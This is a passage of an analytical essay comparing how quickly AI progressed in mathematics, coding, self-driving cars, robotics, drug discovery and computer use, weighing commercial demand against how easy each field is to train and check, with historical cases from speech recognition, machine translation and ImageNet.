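Lean doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people meant to prove. If someone mistakenly defined an even number as a multiple of 4, the proof about sums would still pass, but it would be about the wrong numbers. Yates makes this point in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026), written on the day Alpöge announced his proof. But checking the statement takes much less work than checking the proof. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state in Lean, while Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines. A group of independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs by the next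 day.

OpenAI's results don't show that practice with Lean made its models good at mathematics. Outside mathematicians checked the unit distance proof themselves. For the Navier–Stokes problem, the agents first found a proof, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Some specialist companies work in Lean from the start. AxiomProver, made by the start-up Axiom Math, translates a problem into Lean and develops the proof there, according to Axios's *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

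Mathematicians also want a proof to explain why something is true, which Lean doesn't check. Williams writes that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere. In August, people at OpenAI helped turn its model's arguments into readable papers, and the company has promised to pay for workshops on understanding AI-made results. Models seem to have advanced further in proving theorems than in explaining them, as the verifiability explanation would predict, though there is no good measure of how well they explain.

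### What the proofs cost

Several of the results cost little to produce. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 at an existing model's prices. The wording suggests that this is the total, but Willison (2026) reads it as the cost of each solution, which would make the total roughly $20,000.

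In October, the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. For 706 results, that comes to about 2,100 hours, or 88 days of one model running continuously. Dent reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) that most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent.

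The August figure leaves out failed attempts. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* includes a comment from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, that the company had tried other major problems without success. If nine attempts failed for every one that worked, and each attempt cost $2,000, a solution would have cost $20,000. That is still only the price of 50 hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour.

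The Navier–Stokes problem was far more expensive. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once and had a proof 88 hours after launching the first one. They produced about 130 billion tokens (words or word fragments) on this problem, out of about 300 billion on all the problems OpenAI attempted in the same effort. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

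The teams were small for the size of the work. Axiom translated the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages, into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days, according to its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The project's website names 31 contributors. Even if all of them worked every day, the total would be about 740 person-days, or roughly two years of work for one person. However, Axiom was translating an existing proof, which about 100 mathematicians had found over several decades.

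All these figures measure the cost of using a model that was already good at mathematics, but the two explanations concern the effort that made it good. When OpenAI set its agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem on September 1, it was rushing to use an ability that training had already produced, although it did switch to a further-trained version of the model along the way. A company's decision to spend millions on one proof over a weekend doesn't explain two years of progress.

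Training must have cost much more, because models had so many mathematics tasks to practise on. Mechanize estimates that training on one software engineering task takes $2,400 of computing power. At that rate, training on 100,000 mathematics tasks would cost $240 million. That is a lot for a field with few customers, but only about 1.3% of OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research computing in 2026. No AI company has published what it actually spent on training models in mathematics.

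### Mathematics companies without revenue

Start-ups that specialize in mathematics give a better idea of how little money might be enough. Harmonic raised $75 million in September 2024 and $100 million in July 2025, according to Pulse 2.0's *Harmonic*. It then raised another $120 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion. A Reuters report reposted by LexisNexis called Harmonic a "pre-revenue startup". Axiom raised $64 million in October 2025 and $200 million in March 2026. Sacra's *Axiom Math* says the company had no revenue when investors valued it at about $1.5 billion.

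These rounds total $559 million over about a year and a half, equal to 3% of OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026. The companies may not have spent all the money they raised.

Harmonic's model, Aristotle, also solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems with computer-checked proofs, according to Harmonic's *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence*. The Olympiad took place in the same month as Harmonic's second funding round, so the company probably relied mainly on the $75 million from 2024 and any earlier funding. That is good evidence that gold-medal mathematics didn't require a giant budget. But if Harmonic started from a model another company had released, it also benefited from that company's spending.

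Investors in Harmonic and Axiom evidently expect the companies to have customers eventually. Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026) reports that Harmonic sees a big market in formally checking AI's results, and that its model shows promise in coding and chip design. Sacra mentions quantitative finance as a market for Axiom. Expected sales count as commercial demand, but most of the funding arrived after o1 had shown that models could learn mathematics, so investors may have been responding to the progress rather than causing it.

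### Reasons other than revenue

OpenAI has treated mathematicians more as an audience than as customers. In August it mentioned a programme that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, and in September it declined to claim the $1 million prize for the Navier–Stokes problem. A company seeking income from mathematics would be unlikely to start by giving its product away to its most likely buyers, although free access can win future customers.

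When OpenAI (2026) announced the unit distance result, it called mathematics "a particularly clear testbed for reasoning", because the problems are precise and a long argument works only if every part holds together. It also described such abilities as part of its path towards automated research, including research on AI itself, which is the same motive that favours coding.

Prestige and rivalry evidently mattered too. OpenAI began its September effort after hearing rumours that two of the seven famous Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Sam Altman admitted that the rumours concerned Anthropic's models and said, "We were curious if ours could do it too." OpenAI also said it wanted to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. A public proof is good evidence of a model's ability because outsiders can check it, whereas a company's claim that its model gives good legal advice is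 much harder to confirm.

Recruiting is another plausible reason for AI companies to pursue mathematical results, since Anthropic employs Alpöge and Axiom has hired the number theorist Ken Ono. But the companies could just as well have hired them to help produce those results.

A famous proof may help a company sell coding subscriptions. But if everything that improves a company's reputation counts as a response to demand, the revenue explanation is again too loose for any evidence to refute. A testable version would have to predict that companies train harder on mathematics when customers for other products care about it, and there is no published evidence of that.

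### Does mathematics improve other fields?

Companies might also train models on mathematics because they expect it to help with other tasks. In 2025 The Information reported that some developers at OpenAI and other companies believed a model that learned to solve hard mathematics could use similar reasoning on other problems.

The best controlled evidence on whether training in mathematics improves other abilities comes from small open models. In the 2025 paper *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues first compared more than 20 models that developers had already trained for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other fields. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Copies trained with RL, the method behind o1 and its successors, improved in other fields too, while copies trained to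 imitate worked solutions often lost some of their general abilities. The effect on other fields therefore depended on the training method as well as the subject.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested six fields in another 2025 paper, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. Models improved easily at mathematics, code and science when they practised on other fields. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when they practised on those tasks directly. The researchers think this is because models see much more mathematics, code and science in pretraining. If so, practice on mathematics should help least in fields that are rare in public text, such as a company's internal accounting.

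Both studies used Qwen models, which may respond unusually to RL. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues found that rewarding a Qwen model at random raised its score on a mathematics test by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 points for rewarding correct answers. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Some of the apparent transfer between fields could therefore be RL bringing out skills that a Qwen model already had.

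Results from the leading models suggest that any transfer from mathematics to other tasks has limits. Models have solved nearly all of FrontierMath's problems but fail at most of Surge AI's tax assignments. Williams writes that models able to solve the hardest mathematics problems might still struggle to plan a wedding. Even so, companies could have trained on mathematics because they mistakenly believed the skills would transfer well.

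### Easy to train or heavily favoured?

If mathematics received only a modest increase in effort, its rapid progress is evidence that it is easy to train on. If it received a large increase, companies' priorities were important, but they prioritized mathematics for some reason other than revenue from it. Suppose, for illustration, that mathematics and law started at the same level. Effort in law then doubled twice and law gained 2 points, while mathematics gained 6. If effort in mathematics also doubled twice, its trainability is 3 points per doubling, compared with 1 for law. If effort in mathematics doubled six times, both have a trainability of 1, and the whole gap comes from priorities.

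The published figures don't include the number of doublings, but they show that mathematics got a great many training tasks, each cheap to make and grade. The effort therefore looks large when measured in tasks but fairly small in dollars. Dollars are the better measure here because we want to know what other fields could have achieved with the same money. A company that moved its mathematics budget to law would get far fewer tasks and a less reliable grader. Together with Harmonic's early result, the figures suggest that trainability was the larger cause, though a training budget from OpenAI or Google DeepMind could overturn that judgement.

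Coding revenue might still have paid indirectly for some of the progress in mathematics. OpenAI says that a general-purpose model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, solved the unit distance problem, and the results from Cheng and colleagues suggest that practice on code can improve mathematics. But the same general models were also available for law and tax, and those fields gained much less. Mathematics had too few customers of its own to matter, so if it benefited more from coding revenue, the reason lies in mathematics itself or in how much of it was already in the models' training data.

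## High-demand fields where investment bought less

AI advanced quickly in mathematics even though the field had few customers. Investors put billions of dollars into self-driving cars, general-purpose robots and drug discovery, which had far more commercial promise, but for years these fields produced little that customers could use. Computer use, in which a model operates websites and desktop programs, is a useful comparison because it also lagged until AI companies started buying training material for it.

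### What counts as matching progress

A field matches programming if it gains as much from each doubling of effort, regardless of how much companies spend in total. The comparison also depends on the start date. Driving looks very slow if progress is measured from 2009, when Google began its self-driving project and neural networks were still poor at recognising objects in photographs. It compares better with programming from 2020, when Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix and GPT-3 could only just write simple programs.

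A self-driving car also has to be much more reliable than a coding model. A programmer can use a model that fails at one bug in five, because she can run the tests and discard the bad attempts. Waymo's cars had 201 collisions in 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That is one collision per 166,000 miles, or about one per 8,300 hours if the cars average 20 miles an hour.

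METR's formula for time horizons gives a rough idea of how demanding that is. For a model to fail at one-hour programming tasks as rarely as that, its 50% horizon *h*, in hours, would have to satisfy

log₂ *h* = ln(8,300) / 0.6 ≈ 15

A horizon 15 doublings above one hour is about 33,000 hours, or 16 years of full-time work. Nobody has tested the formula that far out. Collisions are also an imperfect count of failures, because other drivers cause some of them and a car can fail by getting stuck. But driving evidently looks slow partly because it had to be nearly perfect before anyone could sell it.

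Progress was also slower. METR estimated 20 months per doubling for Tesla's software, a rate at which fifteen doublings would take 25 years, compared with five years at four months per doubling.

### Self-driving cars

Google spent about $1.1 billion on self-driving cars from 2009 to 2015. By 2022 the whole industry had spent roughly $100 billion, according to a McKinsey estimate that Max Chafkin cited in Bloomberg's *Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere*. General Motors put more than $10 billion into its subsidiary Cruise, then stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo raised $16 billion in one funding round in February 2026.

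Many forecasts about self-driving cars were wrong. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla's first paid robotaxi rides began in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat.

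Waymo has grown quickly since 2024. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025. By Hubbard's calculation, it gave about 357,000 a week in California alone in September 2026. The service had reached 14 cities by then (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

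Ridership is a poor measure of how well the cars drive. Waymo's California rides fell by 3% between the second and third quarters of 2026, apparently in part because the company had stopped using freeways for more than two months. Over the same period, collisions fell from about 10.3 to 6.0 per million miles. The cars drove some of the extra miles without passengers, but Hubbard calculates that collisions per ride also fell, by about 29%. But in both quarters, the cars needed help from Waymo's remote staff about once every 200 miles.

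Regulators decide where the cars may carry passengers. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In August 2026, the state approved a large expansion of Waymo's service, covering 18 counties. But regulation doesn't explain most of the wait before 2020, because Arizona had welcomed tests on its public roads since 2015 and no company had a car that was ready.

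A greater obstacle was that serious accidents are rare, so it takes a huge amount of driving to find out whether a car is safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated the distance in *Driving to Safety*, using the American rate of about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. A driverless car with exactly that rate would have a chance of about e^(−*n* × 1.09/100,000,000) of driving *n* miles without a fatal accident. This chance falls to 5% at 275 million miles, so a company would need to drive that far without a death to be 95% confident that its cars had a lower rate than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

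Waymo could now cover 275 million miles in about two years at its California rate. Money helped by paying for the fleet, but a company can't put thousands of driverless cars on the road to collect evidence until it already has fairly good evidence that they are safe. Simulators let it practise dangerous situations without hurting anyone, although they include only hazards that somebody has recorded or thought of.

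### General-purpose robots

Heavy investment in general-purpose robots is more recent. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, raised $675 million in early 2024 and more than $1 billion in September 2025. Physical Intelligence, which trains models to control many kinds of robot, raised $400 million in late 2024 and $600 million a year later. These four rounds total about $2.7 billion, not counting investment in many other companies or internal spending by Google and Tesla.

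Results have improved, though no single test covers the whole period. In 2023 Google DeepMind's RT-2, built on a model trained on text and images from the web, succeeded at 62% of tasks in unfamiliar conditions, up from 32% for its predecessor. Factories need far more reliable robots. Even a robot that packed one part a minute with 95% success would make 24 mistakes in an eight-hour shift, and someone would have to stand nearby to correct them.

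General-purpose language models seem to be getting better at robotics too. Anthropic reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company developed these models mainly for other work, so much of that progress is probably spillover from that work.

The main shortage in robotics is recorded data. People have filled the internet with text for their own reasons, but there is no comparable record of what a hand feels and does while folding a shirt, so companies usually have to pay people to steer robots through each task. Physical Intelligence trained its first general model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of robot data, or just over a year of continuous movement. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large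 language model. The ratio between the two is only a loose guide to the shortage, because an hour of reading and an hour of movement don't contain the same amount of information.

Practice on real robots is also slow. Sixty-four attempts at a two-minute task take more than two hours on one robot, plus the time someone spends putting the objects back, while a computer can run 64 attempts at a programming task at once. Simulation avoids this delay for skills such as walking, but soft or slippery objects are harder to simulate accurately enough for skills learned in simulation to carry over to a real robot.

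### Drug discovery

AI can help choose which protein a drug should target, design a molecule, and predict whether it will be toxic. Companies then test the molecule in cells and animals before giving it to people. Phase I trials mainly check safety, phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase III trials test it in more patients. The whole process usually takes more than ten years.

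Investors have also put large sums into AI drug discovery. Xaira Therapeutics started in 2024 with more than $1 billion, and Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, raised $600 million in 2025.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest count of results. By the end of 2023, 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase I had succeeded, well above the historical industry average. In phase II, 4 of 10 had succeeded, which is about average. AI may therefore be good at designing molecules that people can tolerate but no better than average at finding ones that treat disease. Ten results are too few to be sure, since the true phase II success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

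Rentosertib, a lung drug from the company Insilico Medicine, has taken longer to test than to design. Insilico took about 18 months to get from a new target to a molecule ready for formal preclinical testing, which it had by early 2021. Xu, Ren and colleagues published the results of a phase IIa trial in June 2025. After 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fallen by an average of 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. This result is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients, so a larger one is needed to establish whether the drug works.

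An AI company can get 64 scores for one programming task in a single round of training, while the entire field took several years to produce the ten phase II results that Jayatunga and colleagues counted. Better models can shorten the design stage, and money can pay for more trials in parallel, but doctors still have to wait to see whether a drug has stopped a slow disease from progressing.

Regulators cause part of this delay, since they require the trials, and approval and paperwork take time. But the company also needs the trials to find out whether its model was right. If regulators let it sell the drug after phase I, patients would get the drug sooner, but the company still wouldn't know whether it worked.

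### Computer use

AI companies were already investing in computer use by mid-2025, when METR put it about two years behind mathematics and programming. Steelman Labs, which works on computer use, writes in *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) that every major AI lab released a prototype in 2024 or 2025. Kourabi and Patel reported that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites for its browsing agent. By early 2026, office software was a major growth area for environment suppliers. Anthropic bought Vercept, a computer-use start-up, according to GReverse's *How Claude's Computer Use Accuracy Soared from 15% to 72.5%* (2026).

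Scores on OSWorld, the main test of computer use, rose a great deal. The table combines figures from GReverse, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Future Humanism (2026) and R&D World (2026). The later scores come from a corrected version of the test, so small differences mean little.

| Date | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.2% |
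| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% |

The best models surpassed the human score of about 72% on the original tasks within a year of May 2025. Deliberate effort may not explain this, because the models had been improving just as quickly before May 2025. In log-odds, they gained about 0.20 a month from October 2024 to May 2025 and 0.16 a month from then until June 2026. Companies may have had to keep increasing their effort to maintain the pace as the remaining tasks got harder, or general improvements in the models might have produced most of the gain anyway.

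Faulty grading may also have hidden some of the later progress. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) checked 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. If the same share of OSWorld's failure verdicts were wrong, a model that scored 85% would have completed about 87% of the tasks. Qian didn't check for attempts that had wrongly passed.

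OSWorld's tasks are also short, with a median of about two minutes for a person. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder test from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 tasks that take a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expenses claim by reading the company's guide, finding the receipts in an email account, matching them to bank records and looking up employee details in an old report. While it works, a new email may arrive that changes what it should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, it should ask the user before submitting the claim.

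Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of these tasks, compared with more than 83% of those in the older test. It scored 54.8% when the graders gave partial credit. Each attempt cost about $72, or about $350 per completed task, which is probably more than most employers would pay a person for an hour and a half of office work.

Most of the failures examined in *OSWorld* in 2024 came from clicking in the wrong place. In the new test, agents mostly handled the screen well but forgot instructions, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and repairing mistakes. But *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which scores each stage of a task separately, still lists click errors among the main failures.

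METR's formula allows a rough comparison with its 2025 estimate. If every task in the new test took 1.6 hours, a completion rate of 20.6% would imply a horizon of about 20 minutes. METR's figures imply a horizon of around 2 minutes in March 2025, so the horizon would have doubled a little over three times in 15 months, or once every four to five months, similar to the pace METR had found in software. The estimate is shaky because neither of the two models with published results by task length passed even a quarter of the tasks under 45 minutes, so a 50% success rate lies outside the data. The estimate suggests that computer use improved about as fast as programming but doesn't show that it caught up.

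Scores have risen again since June. OpenAI reports 72.6% with partial credit for GPT-6 Astra, which took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev, which tracks results on the test, lists 32.0% as the best score for fully completed tasks, from Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Anthropic reported 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but on tasks and grading it had modified. The model's *System Card* (2026) names computer use as one of the areas with the largest gains and includes a review of the computer-use environments used in training. In July, Steelman Labs, which sells a different approach, called larger models and more tokens "a dead end", but the results since then don't support so strong a claim.

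Computer use was a good candidate for extra effort because developers can copy a website, let an agent make mistakes on it, and reset it. A program can also usually check the result. In OSWorld 2.0, grading by language models accounts for only 11.5% of the total score. The remaining difficulties, such as knowing when to ask a question, are also harder to grade.

### Did the slow fields lack money or methods?

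Someone who thinks demand explains uneven progress could reply that the slow fields progressed slowly because they had less money than language models or used worse methods.

The first reply fails for driving, because the self-driving industry had spent about $100 billion by 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. That is a hundred times what Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. The reply works better for robots. Figure and Physical Intelligence raised $2.7 billion over about two years, a seventh of the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026 alone.

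More money could reduce the shortage of robot data. A company that wanted 100,000 years of recorded movement, to match Goldberg's figure for reading, would need 876 million hours. Paying operators $20 an hour would cost $17.5 billion, which is within reach of the largest AI companies. To finish in a year, however, the company would need about 440,000 people working full time, each with a robot. At an assumed $20,000 each, the robots would cost another $8.8 billion, and somebody would first have to build them. Developer priorities may therefore matter a great deal in robotics, but only over several years.

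The argument about methods is stronger. Self-driving companies spent much of their early money on detailed maps, hand-written rules and separate programs for seeing and steering. Robots improved once developers could start from models already trained on language and pictures. Progress per dollar was therefore slow partly because companies started before the best methods existed, and a comparison that begins in 2009 includes the full cost of that early start in driving's total.

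But the new methods depend on large amounts of data and practice that is easy to repeat. Language models could learn from the internet and practice coding against tests that programmers had already written. Self-driving and robotics companies had to record most of their own data in real time. So these fields lacked a good method partly because of low trainability, the problem Nelson described in fields where people can't easily experiment.

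Computer use shared its office customers and general models with tax and administration, and it improved quickly on tasks that a computer could reset and check. Drug discovery is at the other extreme, because a company that starts a two-year trial today has to wait two years for the result, even with an unlimited budget and a perfect method for designing molecules.

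## Funding and datasets before large language models

Earlier AI research helps test the demand explanation, because governments and other outside funders often decided which fields got money. Researchers also published their datasets and scores, which makes it easier to see whether money, data or a new method came first. Speech recognition, machine translation and image recognition all improved greatly, but the three came in a different order in each field.

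### Speech recognition

In 1971 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a five-year programme on speech. Its target, according to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, was a system that could handle about 1,000 words from cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with less than 10% semantic error (misunderstandings that would make the system do the wrong thing). Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met the target in 1976 with an error rate of about 5%. DARPA then stopped funding this kind of research for ten years.

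When DARPA started funding speech research again in 1986, it used what researchers now call the common-task method. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) explains that several teams get the same data and measurable goal. A neutral body regularly tests their systems by criteria fixed in advance, and the teams then meet and explain what they changed, so that everyone can copy whatever worked. The first tests, planned for March 1987, used both recordings and "live talkers" (Pallett, *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*).

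The usual score was the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missed words + added words) / words spoken

If someone says ten words and the system gets one wrong, misses one and adds one, the error rate is 30%. DARPA moved to harder kinds of speech as systems improved, so the error rate jumped with each new test and then fell again.

| Date | Kind of speech | Best word error rate |
|---|---|---|
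| Early 1990s | Sentences read aloud, 1,000-word vocabulary | under 4% |
| Mid-1990s | Telephone conversations | about 43% |
| 2003 | Telephone conversations, newer test | 20.4% |
| 2004 | The 2003 test again | 16.1% |
| 2017 | Telephone conversations, a test from 2000 | about 5% |

The speech recognition systems of the 1980s and 1990s used hidden Markov models, a method that predates most of this funding. These models treat speech as the output of a sequence of unseen states, such as individual sounds, and calculate which words most probably produced it. Speech Technology Magazine's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* traces the approach to government-sponsored cryptography research in the 1960s. IBM was applying it to speech in the 1970s. DARPA later paid for shared data and contests that helped many teams improve the method.

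Speech research is a good case for testing whether progress followed funding, because DARPA's funding stopped and restarted on known dates. But computers became much faster during the ten-year gap, and IBM kept working on speech without DARPA's money. In their history of the field, Mark Liberman and Charles Wayne credit DARPA's clear targets, its steady funding and the common-task method, but also mention growing data and computing power, according to a summary from AAAI, an association of AI researchers. Wayne managed the DARPA programmes, so he was assessing his own work.

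Credit for individual improvements is just as hard to divide between methods and data. IBM achieved the 2004 result with better methods and about ten times as much training data. In 2011, researchers at Microsoft made a cleaner comparison by replacing part of a standard system with a deep neural network and training it on the same 300 or so hours of recordings. The new method alone cut the error rate on a test of telephone speech by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. Both figures are worse than IBM's because the systems were simpler and had less data.

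The common-task method is much like reinforcement learning, except that researchers used the score to guide their work instead of to adjust a model's weights. Many researchers resented being tested twice a year, but they later began testing their own systems every hour. DARPA had paid to make the field's results easier to check, and could do so fairly cheaply because people mostly agree on which words someone said.

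### Machine translation

US agencies began funding machine translation in the 1950s, mainly to read Russian documents. In October 1963 they asked for independent advice, which led to the creation of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The committee first met in April 1964 and harshly criticized machine translation research in its 1966 report. Its chair, John Pierce of Bell Labs, criticized speech recognition research just as harshly in 1969.

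*ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) recounts how the committee judged translation research by its practical value alone and found little demand. No government translator posts were vacant, and one agency had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 in an average month. "There is no emergency in the field of translation," the committee wrote. It also found machine translations slow and painful to read. They saved the translator's fee, but each reader needed about twice as long, so human translation was cheaper for documents with more than 20 readers.

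The report ended most US government funding for machine translation for about twenty years. This cut is a weak test of how funding affects progress, because the committee recommended it partly in response to poor progress. Slow progress afterwards could be due to the lack of money or to the difficulty that had discouraged funders. Some of the decline also came before the report. Hutchins points out that projects at three universities had ended by 1964, and that Georgetown University's project, which the committee criticised, had received no funding since 1963. Two other projects continued into the 1970s.

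ALPAC wanted some research on language to continue. In a letter printed with the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966), Pierce proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, probably more than machine translation had been getting. The committee put spending over the previous decade at $20 million, but Hutchins thinks American translation research received $12 million to $13 million.

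Demand was greater in Canada, which has two official languages. A government-funded group in Montreal built a system that began translating weather bulletins in 1977. It worked because weather bulletins use a small vocabulary and repeat the same kinds of sentence. ALPAC had considered only the American government's need for translations from Russian, and Hutchins criticises it for ignoring the needs of business.

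Most early machine translation systems used rules written by experts, according to Hutchins's *Machine Translation*. In the late 1980s, IBM researchers who had worked on speech recognition tried to build a system that learned from examples of translation instead. They used the records of Canada's parliament, which publishes its debates in English and French.

Their program compared paired English and French sentences to learn which words correspond. For example, it might be given "the house" paired with "la maison", and "the door" paired with "la porte". At first it treats every French word in a pair as an equally likely translation of every English word in that pair. Because "the" and "la" occur together in both pairs, it then raises the probability that they match. That makes "maison" the likelier translation of "house", and "porte" of "door". Repeating this over many sentences produces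 a table of probable translations without anyone writing a rule.

In an experiment published in 1990, the system used a vocabulary of 1,000 words and translated 48% of 73 test sentences acceptably. By 1993 the researchers were training on about 1.8 million sentence pairs. DARPA began to fund their work only after the first experiments, which applied a method adapted from speech recognition to existing data.

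The parliamentary records are close to a natural experiment because nobody created them for AI. They would have existed whether or not anyone at IBM thought that French would be easy to translate or that customers would pay for it. The US government had cared most about Russian, but the new approach first worked on French, for which data was available. The experiment isn't perfect, because countries keep bilingual records when many people need both languages, so language pairs with good data also tend to have more demand.

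The European Parliament's records make it possible to compare language pairs using roughly equal amounts of data. In 2005 Philipp Koehn, a translation researcher, used them to train systems for all 110 pairings of 11 languages. He scored the systems with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. Spanish to French scored 40.2 and Dutch to Finnish 10.3. The amount of data can't explain that gap, so some language pairs were evidently harder to train systems for. But BLEU exaggerates the difference, because Finnish combines several words' worth of meaning into one long word, and a single wrong ending makes the whole word count as wrong.

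BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002, helped the field to progress. Unlike a transcript, a translation has no single correct answer to check against, so BLEU sometimes penalises a good translation for using different words from the human one. But it was accurate enough on average, and cheap enough, for researchers to test hundreds of small changes. A field without definite answers can therefore improve with a rough automatic score, if the score usually rises when the work gets better.

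Customers influenced which directions of translation researchers worked on. American government sponsors wanted translation into English so they could follow what other countries were saying, while Microsoft worked on translation out of English to sell its products abroad.

### ImageNet

In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, set out to build a collection of labelled photographs far larger than any that existed. She had trouble getting grants. Her first plan was to pay students $10 an hour, but she calculated that they would need about 90 years. Her team instead downloaded pictures from the internet and paid tens of thousands of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to check what was in them. The collection, ImageNet, eventually had more than 14 million images.

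From 2010, an annual contest used part of ImageNet. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. The program then guessed five categories for each new image, and made an error if the right one wasn't among them.

| Year | Winner's error rate |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.6% |
| 2017 | 2.3% |

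Karpathy, then a graduate student, tried the task himself on 1,500 images and got 5.1% wrong.

The 2012 winner was AlexNet, a deep neural network by three researchers at the University of Toronto. The best competing team had an error rate of 26.2%, about ten percentage points higher. Comparing the two teams is similar to comparing companies with different priorities, except that both teams had the same training images and the same test. The gap must therefore come mainly from AlexNet's method and the chips that ran it.

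Researchers had worked out most of the methods that deep networks need by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow to train large ones. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, attributes deep learning's later breakthrough largely to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that companies had developed for video games and film graphics. GPUs do many simple calculations at once, which is what a neural network requires. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another group did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

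Commercial demand for better games therefore helped image recognition, an example of spillover in the simple model of progress. A field's trainability can also change over time, since the same money would have bought far less progress in image recognition before suitable chips existed.

Large investments came after the 2012 breakthrough. Google bought the AlexNet team's company in 2013, and teams from Google and Microsoft won the main contest in 2014 and 2015. Company money may explain much of the fall in the error rate from 16.4% to 3.6%, but it can't explain the earlier drop in 2012. The old method needed the new chips, and it also needed ImageNet because a large network trained on a few thousand pictures tends to memorise them. ImageNet was cheap by the standards of modern AI, so a dataset can change a field without large spending if a suitable method already exists.

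### Popular datasets and popular chips

These three cases are famous because they succeeded, so they could give a misleading idea of how funding and data usually affect research. Studies of the whole field partly avoid this problem.

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examines which datasets researchers used from 2015 to 2020, based on data from the website Papers With Code. The main analysis covers 26,691 papers on 133 research tasks, such as recognising faces. For each task, Koch and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. If a task has four datasets and researchers use one of them 70 times and the others 10 times each, the coefficient is 0.60 after their correction for small samples.

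That was also the median across tasks in 2020. After allowing for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 in five years. Concentration rose more slowly, if at all, in language research. Across all tasks, datasets created by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of recorded uses.

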